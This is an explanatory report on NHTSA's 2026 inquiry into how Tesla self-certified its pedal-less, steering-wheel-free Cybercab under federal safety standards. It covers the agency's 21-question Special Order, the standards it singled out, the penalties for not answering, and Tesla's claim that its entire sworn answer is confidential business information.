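# Tesla's answer to US regulators on whether the Cybercab meets federal safety standards

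## The Cybercab, the US certification system and the start of the inquiry

The Cybercab is a two-seat driverless taxi that Tesla, the US electric-car maker, builds without a fixed steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. In September 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets and enforces US vehicle safety standards, opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car met those standards. It ordered the company to explain the certification under oath by September 30, then moved the deadline to October 30, and Tesla answered. Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reported that the public version of the answer is one sentence, in which Tesla says the entire answer is confidential business information, meaning material that a company asks an agency to withhold as commercially sensitive. NHTSA had published no finding by early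 December 2026, and on December 3 Levin, in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*, still described the agency as investigating.

### The car

Tesla first showed the Cybercab in 2024. It is a low, gold-painted car whose doors swing outward and upward. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), it has two seats and no steering wheel, accelerator pedal or brake pedal. An automated driving system, made up of hardware and software, does all the driving, but only inside zones that Tesla sets. WardsAuto reports that the system senses the road with cameras alone, while rival companies add radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

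Passengers can interrupt a ride by touching "Pull Over" on the central screen or pressing a stop button between the ceiling lights, which also connects them to a Tesla support agent. In an emergency, they can pull the door lever all the way up. This releases the door mechanically, and the car then stops in its lane as soon as it safely can, though at highway speed it may pull over instead. In each case the automated driving system carries out the stop, and none of these controls lets an occupant steer or brake directly.

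NHTSA's description of the car is slightly narrower than Tesla's. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the one-page document that opened the inquiry, NHTSA wrote that the cars have no "permanently attached, conventional manual controls", and gave mirrors, a steering wheel and the two pedals as examples. This wording leaves open the possibility of temporary controls, such as a removable steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA then asked Tesla whether it had used such controls to certify the Cybercab.

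### How a new car reaches US roads

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) are numbered rules on the equipment and performance of new vehicles. The first, on seat belts, took effect in March 1967, and a larger group followed in January 1968, according to NHTSA's quick-reference guide. The people who wrote the standards assumed that vehicles would have human drivers. Standard 135, for instance, requires that a foot control activate the service brakes.

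NHTSA writes the standards but does not check a car against them before it goes on sale. The United States relies on self-certification, in which the manufacturer, and not the government, declares that a vehicle meets every standard that applies to it. Step by step, it works like this:

1. NHTSA issues a standard.
2. The manufacturer satisfies itself, through its own tests or engineering analysis, that its design meets the standard.
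3. The manufacturer fixes a permanent label to each vehicle, certifying that it complies.
4. The manufacturer sells the vehicle or puts it into service.
5. NHTSA may test or investigate the vehicle afterwards.

Manufacturers have some freedom in how they satisfy themselves that a car complies. The standards include test conditions and procedures, but NHTSA (2020) restated in a Federal Register notice its long-held position that these apply to the agency's own compliance tests. A manufacturer does not have to design a car so that NHTSA can run the published test on it, which helps the maker of a car that has no brake pedal for a test driver to press. But the notice concerns how NHTSA tests for a requirement, so the car still has to meet any requirement that applies to it.

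The later checks are selective. NHTSA's compliance office has run a testing programme since 1968, but it issues no approval stickers or certificates. Condon (2026) explained in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk's new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* that regulators open investigations only where they believe a certification might break federal rules. The launch of an unusual car does not automatically lead to one.

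Much of the rest of the world, including the European Union, uses type approval, under which a public authority must check and approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. The American Automotive Policy Council, a lobby group for US carmakers, describes type approval as "verify-but-trust" and the US system as "trust-but verify", and says many manufacturers find the US system more stringent. Under type approval, an authority would have had to decide what a foot-brake rule means for a car with no driver before the public could ride in the Cybercab. In the United States, Tesla could decide this itself, and NHTSA opened its inquiry when the taxis were already on the street.

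### What the Safety Act demands

Self-certification is based on the Safety Act, a 1966 law, since amended, that authorizes NHTSA to set standards, investigate and order recalls. The act is now part of Title 49 of the U.S. Code.

Section 30112 prohibits anyone from manufacturing for sale, selling, offering for sale, importing or introducing into interstate commerce a new vehicle unless it complies with the applicable standards and is covered by a certification. A car that fails a standard is therefore prohibited even if it has a certification label. The prohibition is relevant to the Cybercab because it covers more than sales, and in September 2026 Tesla was charging for rides in Cybercabs but not yet selling them. On a plain reading, a manufacturer that uses its own cars as taxis "introduces" them into commerce, and Tesla's decision to certify the cars is at least consistent with that reading.

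One exception allows established carmakers to put noncomplying vehicles on the road solely for testing or evaluation, if they agree not to sell them afterwards. A paid service open to the public is hard to describe as solely a test. Another exception protects a person who can establish that, despite reasonable care, they had no reason to know that the vehicle did not comply.

Under section 30115 of the U.S. Code, a person may not issue a certificate if, "in exercising reasonable care", that person has reason to know that it is false or misleading in a material respect. The test is therefore what the manufacturer knew, or would have known had it been careful.

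A car can violate one section while its maker complies with the other. Suppose a company tests its brakes thoroughly, certifies the car, and later learns from a government test that the brakes don't meet the standard. The car is then in noncompliance, and according to NHTSA's handbook for manufacturers, the company must notify the agency, owners and dealers, and provide a remedy. But the company may have had good reason to believe its certificate was accurate when it issued it. To judge that, an investigator needs the company's test results, analysis and reasoning from the time. This is probably why NHTSA focused its inquiry on the process and data behind Tesla's certification, even though a look inside the cabin shows that the pedals are missing.

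Neither section explains how reasonable care applies to a possible mistake about the law. Besides measuring a stopping distance wrongly, a company can misread a standard and conclude that the standard does not cover its car. This second kind of mistake is a much greater concern with the Cybercab than with an ordinary new model.

### Three positions on a standard

A manufacturer can take one of three positions on any given standard, and public discussion of the Cybercab often fails to distinguish them. The foot-brake rule can illustrate all three.

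Tesla could claim that the car meets the rule, but it would then have to point to some kind of foot control, perhaps one that was on the car at certification and was removed later.

Tesla could instead seek an exemption, which is NHTSA's permission to build up to 2,500 vehicles a year that do not meet a named standard. The agency grants exemptions for a limited time, after publishing the application and inviting comment. A company that seeks one concedes that the standard applies and that its car does not meet it. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, first tried to self-certify its own pedal-less vehicle, then received an exemption in the summer of 2026.

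Tesla could instead argue that the rule, or part of it, does not apply to a car that isn't designed for a human driver. Under this inapplicability argument, the Cybercab would not need a foot control or permission to omit one, and its production would not be capped.

A company can take different positions on different standards for the same car. For example, it might meet the seat-belt rules but treat the mirror rules as inapplicable.

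At launch, there was little on record about what Tesla had claimed. The company had not applied for an exemption, and it had told NHTSA that the cars complied with "all applicable" standards, a phrase that follows the statute. The phrase would be accurate if the Cybercab met every standard that NHTSA would apply to it, but Tesla could also use it in good faith if it had first set some standards aside as inapplicable. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) presented Tesla's position as that the Cybercab already complies and so needs no exemption, but this does not establish which standards Tesla counted as applicable.

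Tesla had a clear commercial reason to avoid an exemption, which would have covered only about 2 percent of the Cybercabs its Austin factory could build each year. In July 2026, Tesla told shareholders that the factory could build more than 125,000 a year.

### September 3, 2026

Tesla opened the Cybercab service on Thursday, September 3, with an invitation-only event in Austin, Texas. Customers in the city could then book the cars through the company's existing Robotaxi app. Tesla had already been running a robotaxi service with conventional Tesla models in Austin for more than a year, and had extended it to five other cities in Texas and Florida. *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (Rooprai, 2026) reports that Texas records on the morning of September 4 showed 420 autonomous Tesla vehicles, of which 45 were Cybercabs.

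NHTSA had known about the Cybercab long before its launch. Lars Moravy, Tesla's engineering chief, had told investors on an earnings call that the company had been "open and honest" with the agency for years about its plans. He spoke of "a great relationship" with Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, but did not go as far as saying that the two sides fully agreed. In a statement around the time of the launch, quoted in Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab now available for ride-hailing* (2026), the agency said only that it was in touch with Tesla and "monitoring the situation".

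By then Tesla had notified NHTSA that it had certified the cars and planned to add vehicles and locations gradually. NHTSA opened its inquiry on the day of the launch and announced it a day later, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). The inquiry, numbered AQ26002, is an audit query (AQ), a type of investigation that examines how a manufacturer met its legal duties. NHTSA recorded "Public Information" as the prompt and cited no crash or injury in its summary.

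The agency estimated that the inquiry covered 1,000 vehicles, more than twenty times the number of Cybercabs registered in Texas. It did not explain the difference. The estimate most likely includes cars that Tesla had built but not yet registered in the state.

An audit query into certification differs from the investigations Tesla already faced over its driving software, which concern possible safety defects. One of those investigations covers crashes in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility, including one that killed a pedestrian. Another covers dozens of incidents in which Teslas ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. A car can have a safety defect while meeting every federal standard, and NHTSA could conclude that the Cybercab breaks a standard even if the car had never hit anything.

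In its announcement, NHTSA said that it investigates when certified vehicles "appear to not adhere" to the standards, and it described the audit query as an enforcement action. The only issue it singled out was whether Tesla had relied on determinations that certain standards do not apply to its automated vehicles. Raising this issue fell short of an accusation, but it shows that the agency had identified this argument as a likely basis for the certification before Tesla had explained anything under oath. Tesla did not respond to the Associated Press's requests for comment, and its shares fell nearly 6 percent that Friday.

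The agency was rewriting some of the rules at issue. Over the previous year it had begun work on eight sets of rule changes, covering areas including brake pedals, windshield wipers, lighting and rearview mirrors, and it hoped to finish them in the coming months. It said that until then "existing standards remain in force". Morrison added that NHTSA supports the safe deployment of automated vehicles, but that as the regulator "we need to ensure that all of our laws are followed".

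That answers one possible defence, that a car need not meet rules the government itself considers out of date. It doesn't affect the argument that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab, since a standard can be in force and still not cover a particular kind of vehicle. NHTSA needed Tesla to explain which standards it had treated as inapplicable and why. On September 10 the agency issued a Special Order, a legally binding set of 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath.

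## The 21 questions Tesla had to answer under oath

Section 30166 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Transportation require any person to answer specific questions, under oath if the Secretary chooses. The Secretary has delegated this power to NHTSA's chief counsel. Lambert (2026) reported in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* that the chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, signed the Cybercab order. It went to Tesla's head of litigation and an associate general counsel for regulatory matters.

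NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) opens with the law on certification and then demands the process and technical data behind Tesla's claim of compliance. Lambert called the order an escalation of the audit query and wrote that NHTSA was asking Tesla to defend a certification the agency "suspects can't be defended". Most of the order does not express that suspicion. The clearest exception is the brake pedal, on which NHTSA stated its own view of what the standard requires and left Tesla little room to disagree.

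### What the officer had to swear

A responsible Tesla officer had to sign an affidavit with the answers, stating that he or she had directed an inquiry "reasonably calculated" to make the answers and documents complete and correct. The officer also had to state that Tesla had searched its files diligently and handed over what it found, and that the answers responded completely and correctly to the order.

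Tesla's sworn answers were bound to mix facts with legal positions. If Tesla wrote that a Cybercab had stopped within a certain distance in a test, that would be a factual claim, and giving a false figure would be a false statement. If Tesla wrote that the mirror rules do not apply to the car, the officer would be vouching that this was the company's position and that it had given its whole basis for it. NHTSA or a court could later reject the argument without anyone having lied. The answers are therefore good evidence of what Tesla did and what it relied on, but much weaker evidence that the Cybercab meets the standards.

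### The penalties for not answering

If Tesla failed to respond fully or truthfully, NHTSA could refer the matter to the Department of Justice, which could sue to compel answers. Tesla could also face civil penalties of up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of daily violations. The larger figure featured prominently in press coverage, but a company would have to hold out for a very long time to owe it:

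$139,356,994 ÷ $27,874 per day ≈ 4,999.5 days

At the daily rate, the fine reaches its maximum on the 5,000th day, after more than 13 and a half years. If Tesla had ignored the order from the day after the extended deadline of October 30, 2026, the fine would have reached the maximum in July 2040. A full year without a response would have cost Tesla about $10.2 million.

Congress set this ratio in the statute, with $21,000 a day and a maximum of $105 million, exactly 5,000 times as much. The government adjusts both amounts for inflation. An earlier Special Order that NHTSA sent to Tesla, in investigation PE21020, contains the same sentence with $22,992 a day and a maximum of $114,954,525, again about 5,000 times as much. The figures are standard, so they do not indicate how seriously the agency took the Cybercab.

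The statute sets the daily fine per violation. If NHTSA counted each of the 21 unanswered requests as a separate violation, and a court agreed, the fine would reach the maximum after about eight months. The order does not propose counting this way, and a lawsuit to compel answers would probably have put pressure on Tesla sooner than the accumulating fines.

The order also warns that falsifying or withholding information may lead to a fine, up to 15 years in prison, or both. The section it cites, 30170, is narrower than this warning and covers only people who make false statements with the specific intention of misleading the government about safety defects that have caused death or serious injury. NHTSA had cited no crash or injury, so a 15-year sentence looks unlikely on the facts known when it sent the order. The general federal law against false statements, which carries up to five years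 in prison in most cases, would better fit a lie about certification.

### The fleet and the list of standards

In request 1, NHTSA asked for basic facts about the cars, starting with their level of automation on the 0-to-5 scale of SAE International, an engineering standards body. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), written for fire and rescue crews, had already classified the car as level 4, meaning the system does all the driving within set limits and doesn't rely on a human to take over. NHTSA also asked for those limits: the maximum speed, types of road, geographical boundaries, hours and weather conditions for each place where Tesla ran the cars or expected to.

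Tesla also had to give the total number of cars. The sworn figure would replace NHTSA's estimate and might explain why that estimate differs from the Texas registrations. Request 2 covered the company's plans for adding cars and cities. Those plans would show the agency how quickly any noncompliance could spread, though they don't affect whether a given Cybercab complies.

The agency also asked for a photograph of the certification label. According to Tesla's emergency guide, the label is on the pillar of the "driver's" side door (the quotation marks are Tesla's). Such labels give the date of manufacture and the type of vehicle, and state that the vehicle conforms to all applicable standards. They do not list those standards, so a label reveals little about what a manufacturer has claimed.

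Requests 3 and 4 deal with that gap. NHTSA told Tesla to list every standard that applies to the Cybercab and to which it certified the car, and to describe in detail how it decided which standards, or parts of standards, applied. Tesla therefore had to explain what "all applicable" covered. A full reply to request 4 should also show when Tesla made these decisions. An analysis dated before the first label went on a car would support a claim of reasonable care far better than one that lawyers wrote after September 10.

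### Temporary controls

Requests 5 to 7 follow up on the phrase "permanently attached" in NHTSA's opening document. The agency asked Tesla to confirm whether a human could drive the cars using temporarily attached controls. It also asked whether such controls, or any other equipment for a human driver, were part of the basis for certification and, if so, for which standards. Tesla also had to explain how removing the equipment is consistent with the make-inoperative prohibition, the Safety Act's ban on certain businesses disabling equipment installed to meet a safety standard.

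If Tesla replies to request 6 that it did not rely on temporary controls, request 7 matters much less, and the company has to justify the missing pedals and mirrors in some other way. If it did rely on them, it can claim literal compliance with several standards, but it must then defend sending the cars out without the equipment. CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* noted that the sequence raises this possibility but does not establish that Tesla did this.

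Tesla had already disclosed that some Cybercabs have driver controls. A page near the end of its emergency guide, dated June 8, 2026, describes variants with a steering wheel and pedals, built "to facilitate testing and validation of safety systems". Both the wheel and pedals are electronic, and the wheel has no mechanical link to the front tyres. These variants also have the driver's side airbag inside the steering wheel and extra supports and cabling for the steering column, and a child seat can no longer go on that side.

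Tesla evidently knows how to build a Cybercab that a person can drive, so request 5 is more than a hypothetical question. But the guide includes nothing about whether Tesla used the variants for certification, or whether the cars now carrying passengers ever had such controls. The changes to the airbag and the supports also suggest a more substantial conversion than temporarily plugging in a wheel and pedals. Tesla may have a simpler kit for the ordinary car, or none at all. NHTSA asked about the "subject vehicles", so describing only the test variants would not have answered its question.

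### Proof, contrary evidence and claimed inapplicability

Request 8 required Tesla to explain how it had determined that the car complied with each standard on its list. Tesla had to state whether it had used engineering analysis, physical tests, simulations or something else. Some standards can be met in more than one way, and for these Tesla had to name the option it had chosen. An investigator who didn't know this could test the car against the wrong option.

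In request 9, NHTSA asked for any information indicating that the cars do not comply. Tesla had to produce even results it regarded as "a non-test, a failure, or otherwise invalid". If engineers ran a brake test, got a bad result, blamed a faulty sensor and ran the test again, Tesla would have to hand over both results. It could still argue that the first was invalid, but NHTSA could judge that for itself. A discarded failure could also have given Tesla reason to know that its certificate was false.

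In Request 10, NHTSA asked Tesla to list any standard, or "aspect" of one, that applies to passenger cars under federal regulations but that Tesla contends does not apply to the Cybercab. Its example was the argument that a standard was written with only human drivers in mind.

For each item on the list, Tesla also had to explain whether its certification rests on the claim that the requirement does not apply or on other facts. This makes it harder for the company to keep two defences available. For example, Tesla might believe that the mirror rules do not apply, but also have certified the car with temporary mirrors in case NHTSA disagreed. That would be legitimate, but Tesla would have to set out both positions and say which one supports the certification label on the car.

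NHTSA can also check the reply by combining Tesla's answers to requests 3 and 10. The standards to which Tesla certified the car, plus those it considers inapplicable, should add up to all the standards that the regulations apply to passenger cars. If a standard were missing from both lists, the agency would know to look into it.

### The standards that NHTSA singled out

From request 11 onward, NHTSA asked about individual standards. In requests 11 to 17, the company had to answer for the car as passengers would use it. NHTSA also repeatedly required Tesla to describe in detail any way its answer would differ if temporary equipment such as driver controls were installed.

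The table sets out the provisions that NHTSA raised. Each of them, in its own way, assumes a person at the controls.

| Standard | What the text requires | What the Cybercab visibly lacks | What a satisfactory answer would have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 101, controls and displays | A belted driver can operate the listed controls and see the listed warning lights and gauges, and their markings appear upright to the driver | A driving position with controls around it | Which listed items the car has, where they are, and who counts as the driver able to reach and see them |
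| FMVSS 102, shift position | If the transmission has a park position, the driver can see the available positions and the one selected whenever the car can shift or is out of park | A gear lever, and a driver to read the display | That a screen shows the positions at the required times, or why the display rule does not bind |
| FMVSS 108, turn signal | The operating unit is "self-canceling by steering wheel rotation", and the driver can also cancel it by hand | A steering wheel and a turn-signal lever | That such a unit was present at certification, or why software may do its job |
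| FMVSS 111, mirrors and rear image | An inside mirror and a driver's-side outside mirror, each "of unit magnification", and an image of the area behind the car when it reverses | The mirrors | Where the mirrors were at certification, or why none are needed, and that the rear image meets the detailed rules |
| FMVSS 135, service brakes | "The service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control" | A brake pedal | A foot control on the car at certification, or why this sentence does not bind |

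Tesla's task was probably easiest with FMVSS 101, which covers items such as lamps, wipers and the speedometer. Its rules on controls apply only to controls the car has, so leaving one out does not break this standard, although another standard may require it. Warning lights are more complicated. Tesla's rider guide describes a status bar at the top of the central touchscreen that shows "vehicle telltales", the regulations' term for warning lights and similar signals. Someone in either seat can presumably see them. In Request 11, NHTSA cited three paragraphs of the standard, which refer to what a driver can reach and see, and required Tesla to say whether the telltales meet them.

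The same screen could help Tesla with FMVSS 102. The Cybercab has shift positions, since Tesla's rider guide says the car shifts itself into Park at the end of a trip, and the emergency guide warns against pushing it when it isn't in Neutral. But the rider guide's description of the status bar mentions door locks, the camera and microphone, and airbags, but not a gear display. Such a display might come under "vehicle telltales", or appear only when the car is in a service mode. Tesla's answer to Request 12 would establish whether the car has one. If it doesn't, Tesla could add one with a software update more easily than it could add a pedal.

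NHTSA worded request 13, on turn signals, more tightly. The difficulty is with the device that switches the signal on and off. FMVSS 108, which covers a car's lamps, specifies that the steering wheel must cancel the signal, as it does in an ordinary car when the driver turns it back after a corner, so that the signal is not left flashing. Nothing suggests that the Cybercab cannot signal a turn, and its software could presumably cancel the signal more reliably than a cam on a steering column. Tesla had to say whether the car has a signal that the steering wheel cancels and whether it has a manual control. If the car lacked either, Tesla had to explain how it had determined that the car complied with the relevant paragraph. NHTSA did not offer inapplicability as a possible answer there, though Tesla could still claim it under request 10.

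In request 14, NHTSA asked directly whether Tesla had determined that any or all of FMVSS 111's section on passenger cars does not apply, and why. Requests 15 and 16 covered the inside and outside mirrors. "Unit magnification" means that a mirror is flat, so objects look the same size as they would if seen directly. Tesla's emergency guide says the car has no side mirrors and describes cameras on the front fenders. Cameras alone do not meet the mirror requirement as it stands. The Cybercab in its everyday form visibly lacks side mirrors, so request 16 is useful because Tesla must also say whether temporary equipment on the car changes the answer, and supply a drawing if there is a mirror.

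Request 17 concerns the rear image. Since 2018, new passenger cars have had to show the operator an area behind the vehicle 10 feet wide and 20 feet long, and the image must appear within two seconds of the start of reversing. The rule also covers the image's size, how long it stays on and how well the equipment withstands heat, humidity and corrosion. The Cybercab has a large screen and depends on cameras to drive, so Tesla may be able to meet most of these requirements as written. It would still have to say whether an image on a screen between two passengers counts as shown to the operator.

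Request 19 was the hardest to answer. According to CarScoops, NHTSA quoted the sentence in FMVSS 135 that requires a foot control, reminded Tesla that a manufacturer cannot certify compliance with it without a foot-operated service brake, and asked for a detailed explanation of how the Cybercab complies. The agency mostly asked what Tesla had done to meet the other standards, but here it first ruled out the possible answer that the car's software replaces the pedal.

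The foot-control sentence in FMVSS 135 specifies a piece of equipment, so a Cybercab could not satisfy it through braking performance alone. Other parts of the standard do set performance limits. In the basic test with cold brakes, for instance, a car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 metres, with a force on the pedal of between 65 and 500 newtons. Tesla could show that a Cybercab stops within that distance, and NHTSA's 2020 notice on test procedures would support triggering the brakes electronically in Tesla's own tests.

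The agency had signalled its reading of the rule before the launch. *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* (Popa, 2026) reported in June that the Department of Transportation had proposed removing the brake pedal requirement for vehicles built exclusively for autonomous driving. The proposal suggests that the department thought the requirement covered such vehicles. Tesla could reply that the requirement already didn't apply to them and that the change would only clarify this, but NHTSA's reminder in request 19 makes that harder to argue.

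As a rough comparison, Zoox asked for an exemption from parts of eight standards for its driverless car, according to a Federal Register notice (NHTSA, 2026). They included FMVSS 108, 111 and 135, the standards for which Tesla has the most obvious gaps to explain. Zoox did not ask for an exemption from FMVSS 101 or 102, so it evidently believed it could deal with those without one. Two other standards in Zoox's request cover windshield defrosting and wiping. If Tesla had treated either of these as inapplicable to the Cybercab, it would have had to say so in its answer to request 10.

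Tesla had no exemption for any of them, and CarScoops reported that NHTSA also asked how the Cybercab complies without one.

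## What Tesla filed and why the public cannot read it

NHTSA issued the Special Order on September 10, 2026, and gave Tesla 20 days to answer its 21 requests. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, until November 25. NHTSA granted 30 days, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026), so the answers became due on October 30. Rivers wrote that the agency had "split the difference", as Tesla received just over half the extra time it wanted.

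Rivers reported on November 6 that Tesla had responded. The report did not give the filing date. The public version contains one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." NHTSA staff can read the full answer, so the secrecy need not slow the investigation, but it prevents riders, prospective buyers, rival companies and others from checking Tesla's reasoning.

"This file" could mean only part of Tesla's response. Tesla was responding to 21 requests, several of them for documents or drawings, so it may well have submitted more than one file. Rivers took the sentence to cover the whole response and reported no other public part of it.

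### How the extension compares with an earlier one

Tesla's requests to NHTSA for more time can be very specific. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records one such request in investigation PE25012, which concerns Tesla's driver-assistance software and traffic violations. NHTSA had sent Tesla questions on December 3, 2025, with answers due on January 19. A week before the deadline, Tesla asked to delay its answers to questions 2 to 11 until February 23. NHTSA granted the full request three days later.

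Tesla gave its reasons for the extension question by question. It said that about two weeks of the original period had fallen over Christmas and New Year, and that it was answering two other NHTSA investigations at the same time. For question 3, it added that a keyword search had returned many irrelevant records and that staff still had to read 8,313 records by hand, at about 300 a day. That is about 28 working days, close to the six weeks between Tesla's request and the new date. Questions 4 to 6 depended on the result of that review, and Tesla warned that it expected to ask for a second extension on those.

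Neither Rivers nor EconoTimes gives Tesla's reasons for wanting eight more weeks on the Cybercab, and the reasons from PE25012 don't fit this case well. Most of the Cybercab requests concern decisions that Tesla must have made before it put a certification label on a car, so it should already have had much of the material. But a Tesla officer had to vouch that the company had searched its files diligently, including for tests that had gone badly, and such a search can take weeks even in a well-organized company. The request for more time is therefore poor evidence that Tesla lacked an analysis.

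Twenty days was also short by NHTSA's usual practice. Tesla had 47 days to answer the PE25012 questions before any extension. The extra 30 days gave it 50 to answer the Cybercab questions.

It is unclear whether Tesla had to answer anything by September 30. In PE25012, the answer to question 1 was still due on the original date. During a 2021 investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, the company submitted a partial response by the original deadline, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2021). For the Cybercab, EconoTimes gives one new date for the sworn response and mentions no partial answer, which suggests that NHTSA moved the whole deadline.

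### How a confidentiality claim works at NHTSA

To keep information in a filing permanently secret, a company must follow the procedure in *Part 512—Confidential Business Information* (2003), published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Stamping the filing is not enough. The company must send NHTSA's chief counsel a complete copy and a redacted copy that omits everything it wants kept confidential. It must mark each confidential page and, if it claims only part of a page, bracket that part. NHTSA releases the redacted copy to the public.

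The one-sentence document is probably Tesla's redacted copy. If so, it shows that Tesla claimed confidentiality for its entire answer, but not that NHTSA accepted the claim.

Tesla also had to justify its confidentiality claim. Under Part 512, a company must describe the information, name the legal ground for withholding it and state how long it should stay confidential. If the company argues that disclosure would cause competitive harm, it must explain the effects of disclosure and why the harm would be substantial. One explanation may cover many items, but NHTSA may deny a claim because of "general or nonspecific assertions."

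A company official must certify a confidentiality claim under penalty of perjury, stating that, to the best of their knowledge, the information has never become available outside the company, apart from any exceptions they list. Blaine (2025), a senior regulatory lawyer at Tesla, made such a statement in *Certificate in Support of Request for Confidentiality* after personally questioning the responsible staff about the material in another filing.

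NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, who also signed the Special Order, decides whether the material qualifies as confidential. Until he rules, NHTSA keeps it confidential, provided Tesla filed its claim properly. If someone requests the material under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), he has 20 working days to rule, or 30 in unusual circumstances, and can extend the period for good cause. Without such a request, he only has to rule within "a reasonable period of time".

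If Simshauser refused all or part of the claim, he would have to give Tesla his reasons in writing. Tesla would then have 20 working days to ask him to reconsider, and the material would stay sealed while he reconsidered. After a second refusal, NHTSA would normally wait another 20 working days before releasing anything, which would give Tesla time to seek a court order. Even a prompt refusal could therefore leave the answer sealed for about two months. If the claim succeeded, the chief counsel could still revise his decision later if the facts or the law changed, if time passed, or if he found that it was wrong.

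There is no public sign that NHTSA has ruled on Tesla's claim. It could have ruled without announcing it, because Part 512 requires the chief counsel to notify the company but not the public. It would also not be unusual if NHTSA had not ruled by early December. Even if somebody had filed a FOIA request on the day Rivers's article appeared, the basic response period of 20 working days would have run until December 8.

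### The trade-secret exemption

FOIA gives anyone the right to request records from a federal agency, subject to exemptions. The fourth exemption covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from outside the government. Part 512 defines a trade secret narrowly, as a secret and commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device used to make or process goods. The design of the Cybercab's braking system might qualify, but an argument about what "driver" means in a federal regulation almost certainly would not, because it isn't used to make or process goods.

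Tesla would therefore have to defend its legal reasoning as confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made that easier in 2019 with *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Many lower courts had required proof that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected this test and held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and has given it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether information given without such an assurance also qualifies.

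NHTSA's regulation is older than the ruling and still lists competitive harm as a ground for secrecy, along with anything else that FOIA protects. Tesla has made both arguments. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), a November 21 letter about a different audit query, claimed that disclosure would show competitors how Tesla's software and vehicles work and how the company investigates incidents. Tesla added that "nefarious actors" could use the material to smear its brand. It also quoted the *Argus Leader* ruling, said NHTSA had long treated this kind of information as confidential, and asked for secrecy "in perpetuity".

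Much of this is standard text. Tesla sent a second *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) on December 10 in another investigation, and it repeats most of the first letter word for word. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), from March, opens the same way. Tesla probably made a similar case for the Cybercab answer, though Rivers mentions no such letter. In the two 2025 letters, Tesla requested secrecy only for material it had marked as confidential.

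Tesla has claimed confidentiality for entire responses before, as it did in the 2021 Autopilot investigation, according to Carrier Management. In June 2025, Reuters reported that Tesla had told NHTSA its answers about the safety of its robotaxis in Texas were confidential. Given this history, Tesla might well have made the same blanket claim for a strong Cybercab answer, so the claim is weak evidence that the answer contains anything unusually damaging.

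NHTSA said at the time, according to Shepardson, that federal law limits what the agency can publish once a company has marked material confidential. That is accurate but incomplete, because under Part 512 the company's label protects the material only until the chief counsel rules on the confidentiality claim.

### What the Safety Act lets NHTSA disclose

The Safety Act's own disclosure provision, section 30167, reproduced in GovInfo's *Disclosure of information by the Secretary of Transportation*, allows the release of trade secrets and similar confidential material in only four situations. Officials who carry out the act may see the material, and NHTSA may use it in a proceeding under the act if it is relevant. The agency may also publish it in a form that preserves confidentiality. The Secretary of Transportation may release it to the public after deciding that this is necessary to carry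 out the act's purpose of reducing traffic accidents, deaths and injuries.

Within those limits, section 30167 also requires the Secretary to release information about a defect or noncompliance that he decides will help notify owners and remedy the cars. He must also release what the act requires the agency to disclose when it makes an initial decision that a vehicle does not comply. Under the eCFR's text of Part 512, NHTSA's administrator decides whether to release the information and must normally give the company 20 working days' notice, with reasons and a chance to comment. The administrator must also consider how to release the information with the least possible harm to the company.

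The public's chance of reading Tesla's reasoning about the Cybercab therefore depends partly on the outcome of the inquiry. If NHTSA decided that the car did not comply, it would have to publish at least some of the relevant information. If it accepted Tesla's position, it would not have to, and the public might never see the interpretation of the standards that had allowed a car without a brake pedal onto the road. Yet other manufacturers would find the reasoning most useful in that case, since they could rely on it too.

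Under Section 30167, NHTSA cannot withhold the answer from a congressional committee authorized to have it. A court can also order its release. Either way, more people could read the answer without a ruling from the chief counsel, although the committee or court might keep it private.

### Whether the whole answer deserves secrecy

Tesla has a good case for withholding from the public some of what NHTSA requested. Test results and simulations cost money to produce, and a competitor could learn from them how Tesla had solved a problem. Request 2 covers plans for adding cars and cities, which rivals would like to know. Part 512 presumes that disclosing certain material would cause competitive harm, including engineering drawings that a rival would need to make the product easily, and future production or sales figures for a specific model. Tesla might also reasonably worry about request 9,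 which required it to hand over test results it considered invalid. A critic could publish a failed run without mentioning that a sensor had broken.

Another argument for secrecy is that it makes companies franker with their regulator. This argument has some force when companies volunteer information, but much less when they answer a Special Order, which NHTSA can ask the Department of Justice to enforce in court.

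The case for confidentiality is hardest to make for Tesla's legal reading of the standards. Tesla could argue that the reading is worth a great deal of money because, if the inapplicability argument works, a rival could copy it and skip the exemption process, with its limit of 2,500 vehicles a year. But the value would come from correctly interpreting a public rule that every manufacturer has to follow, and it is hard to see why one company should have exclusive use of that interpretation. After *Argus Leader*, a dispute over this part of the answer would probably depend on whether such an interpretation counts as commercial information and on what assurance of privacy NHTSA gave. Part 512 offers at most a conditional assurance, since it provides for release in several circumstances.

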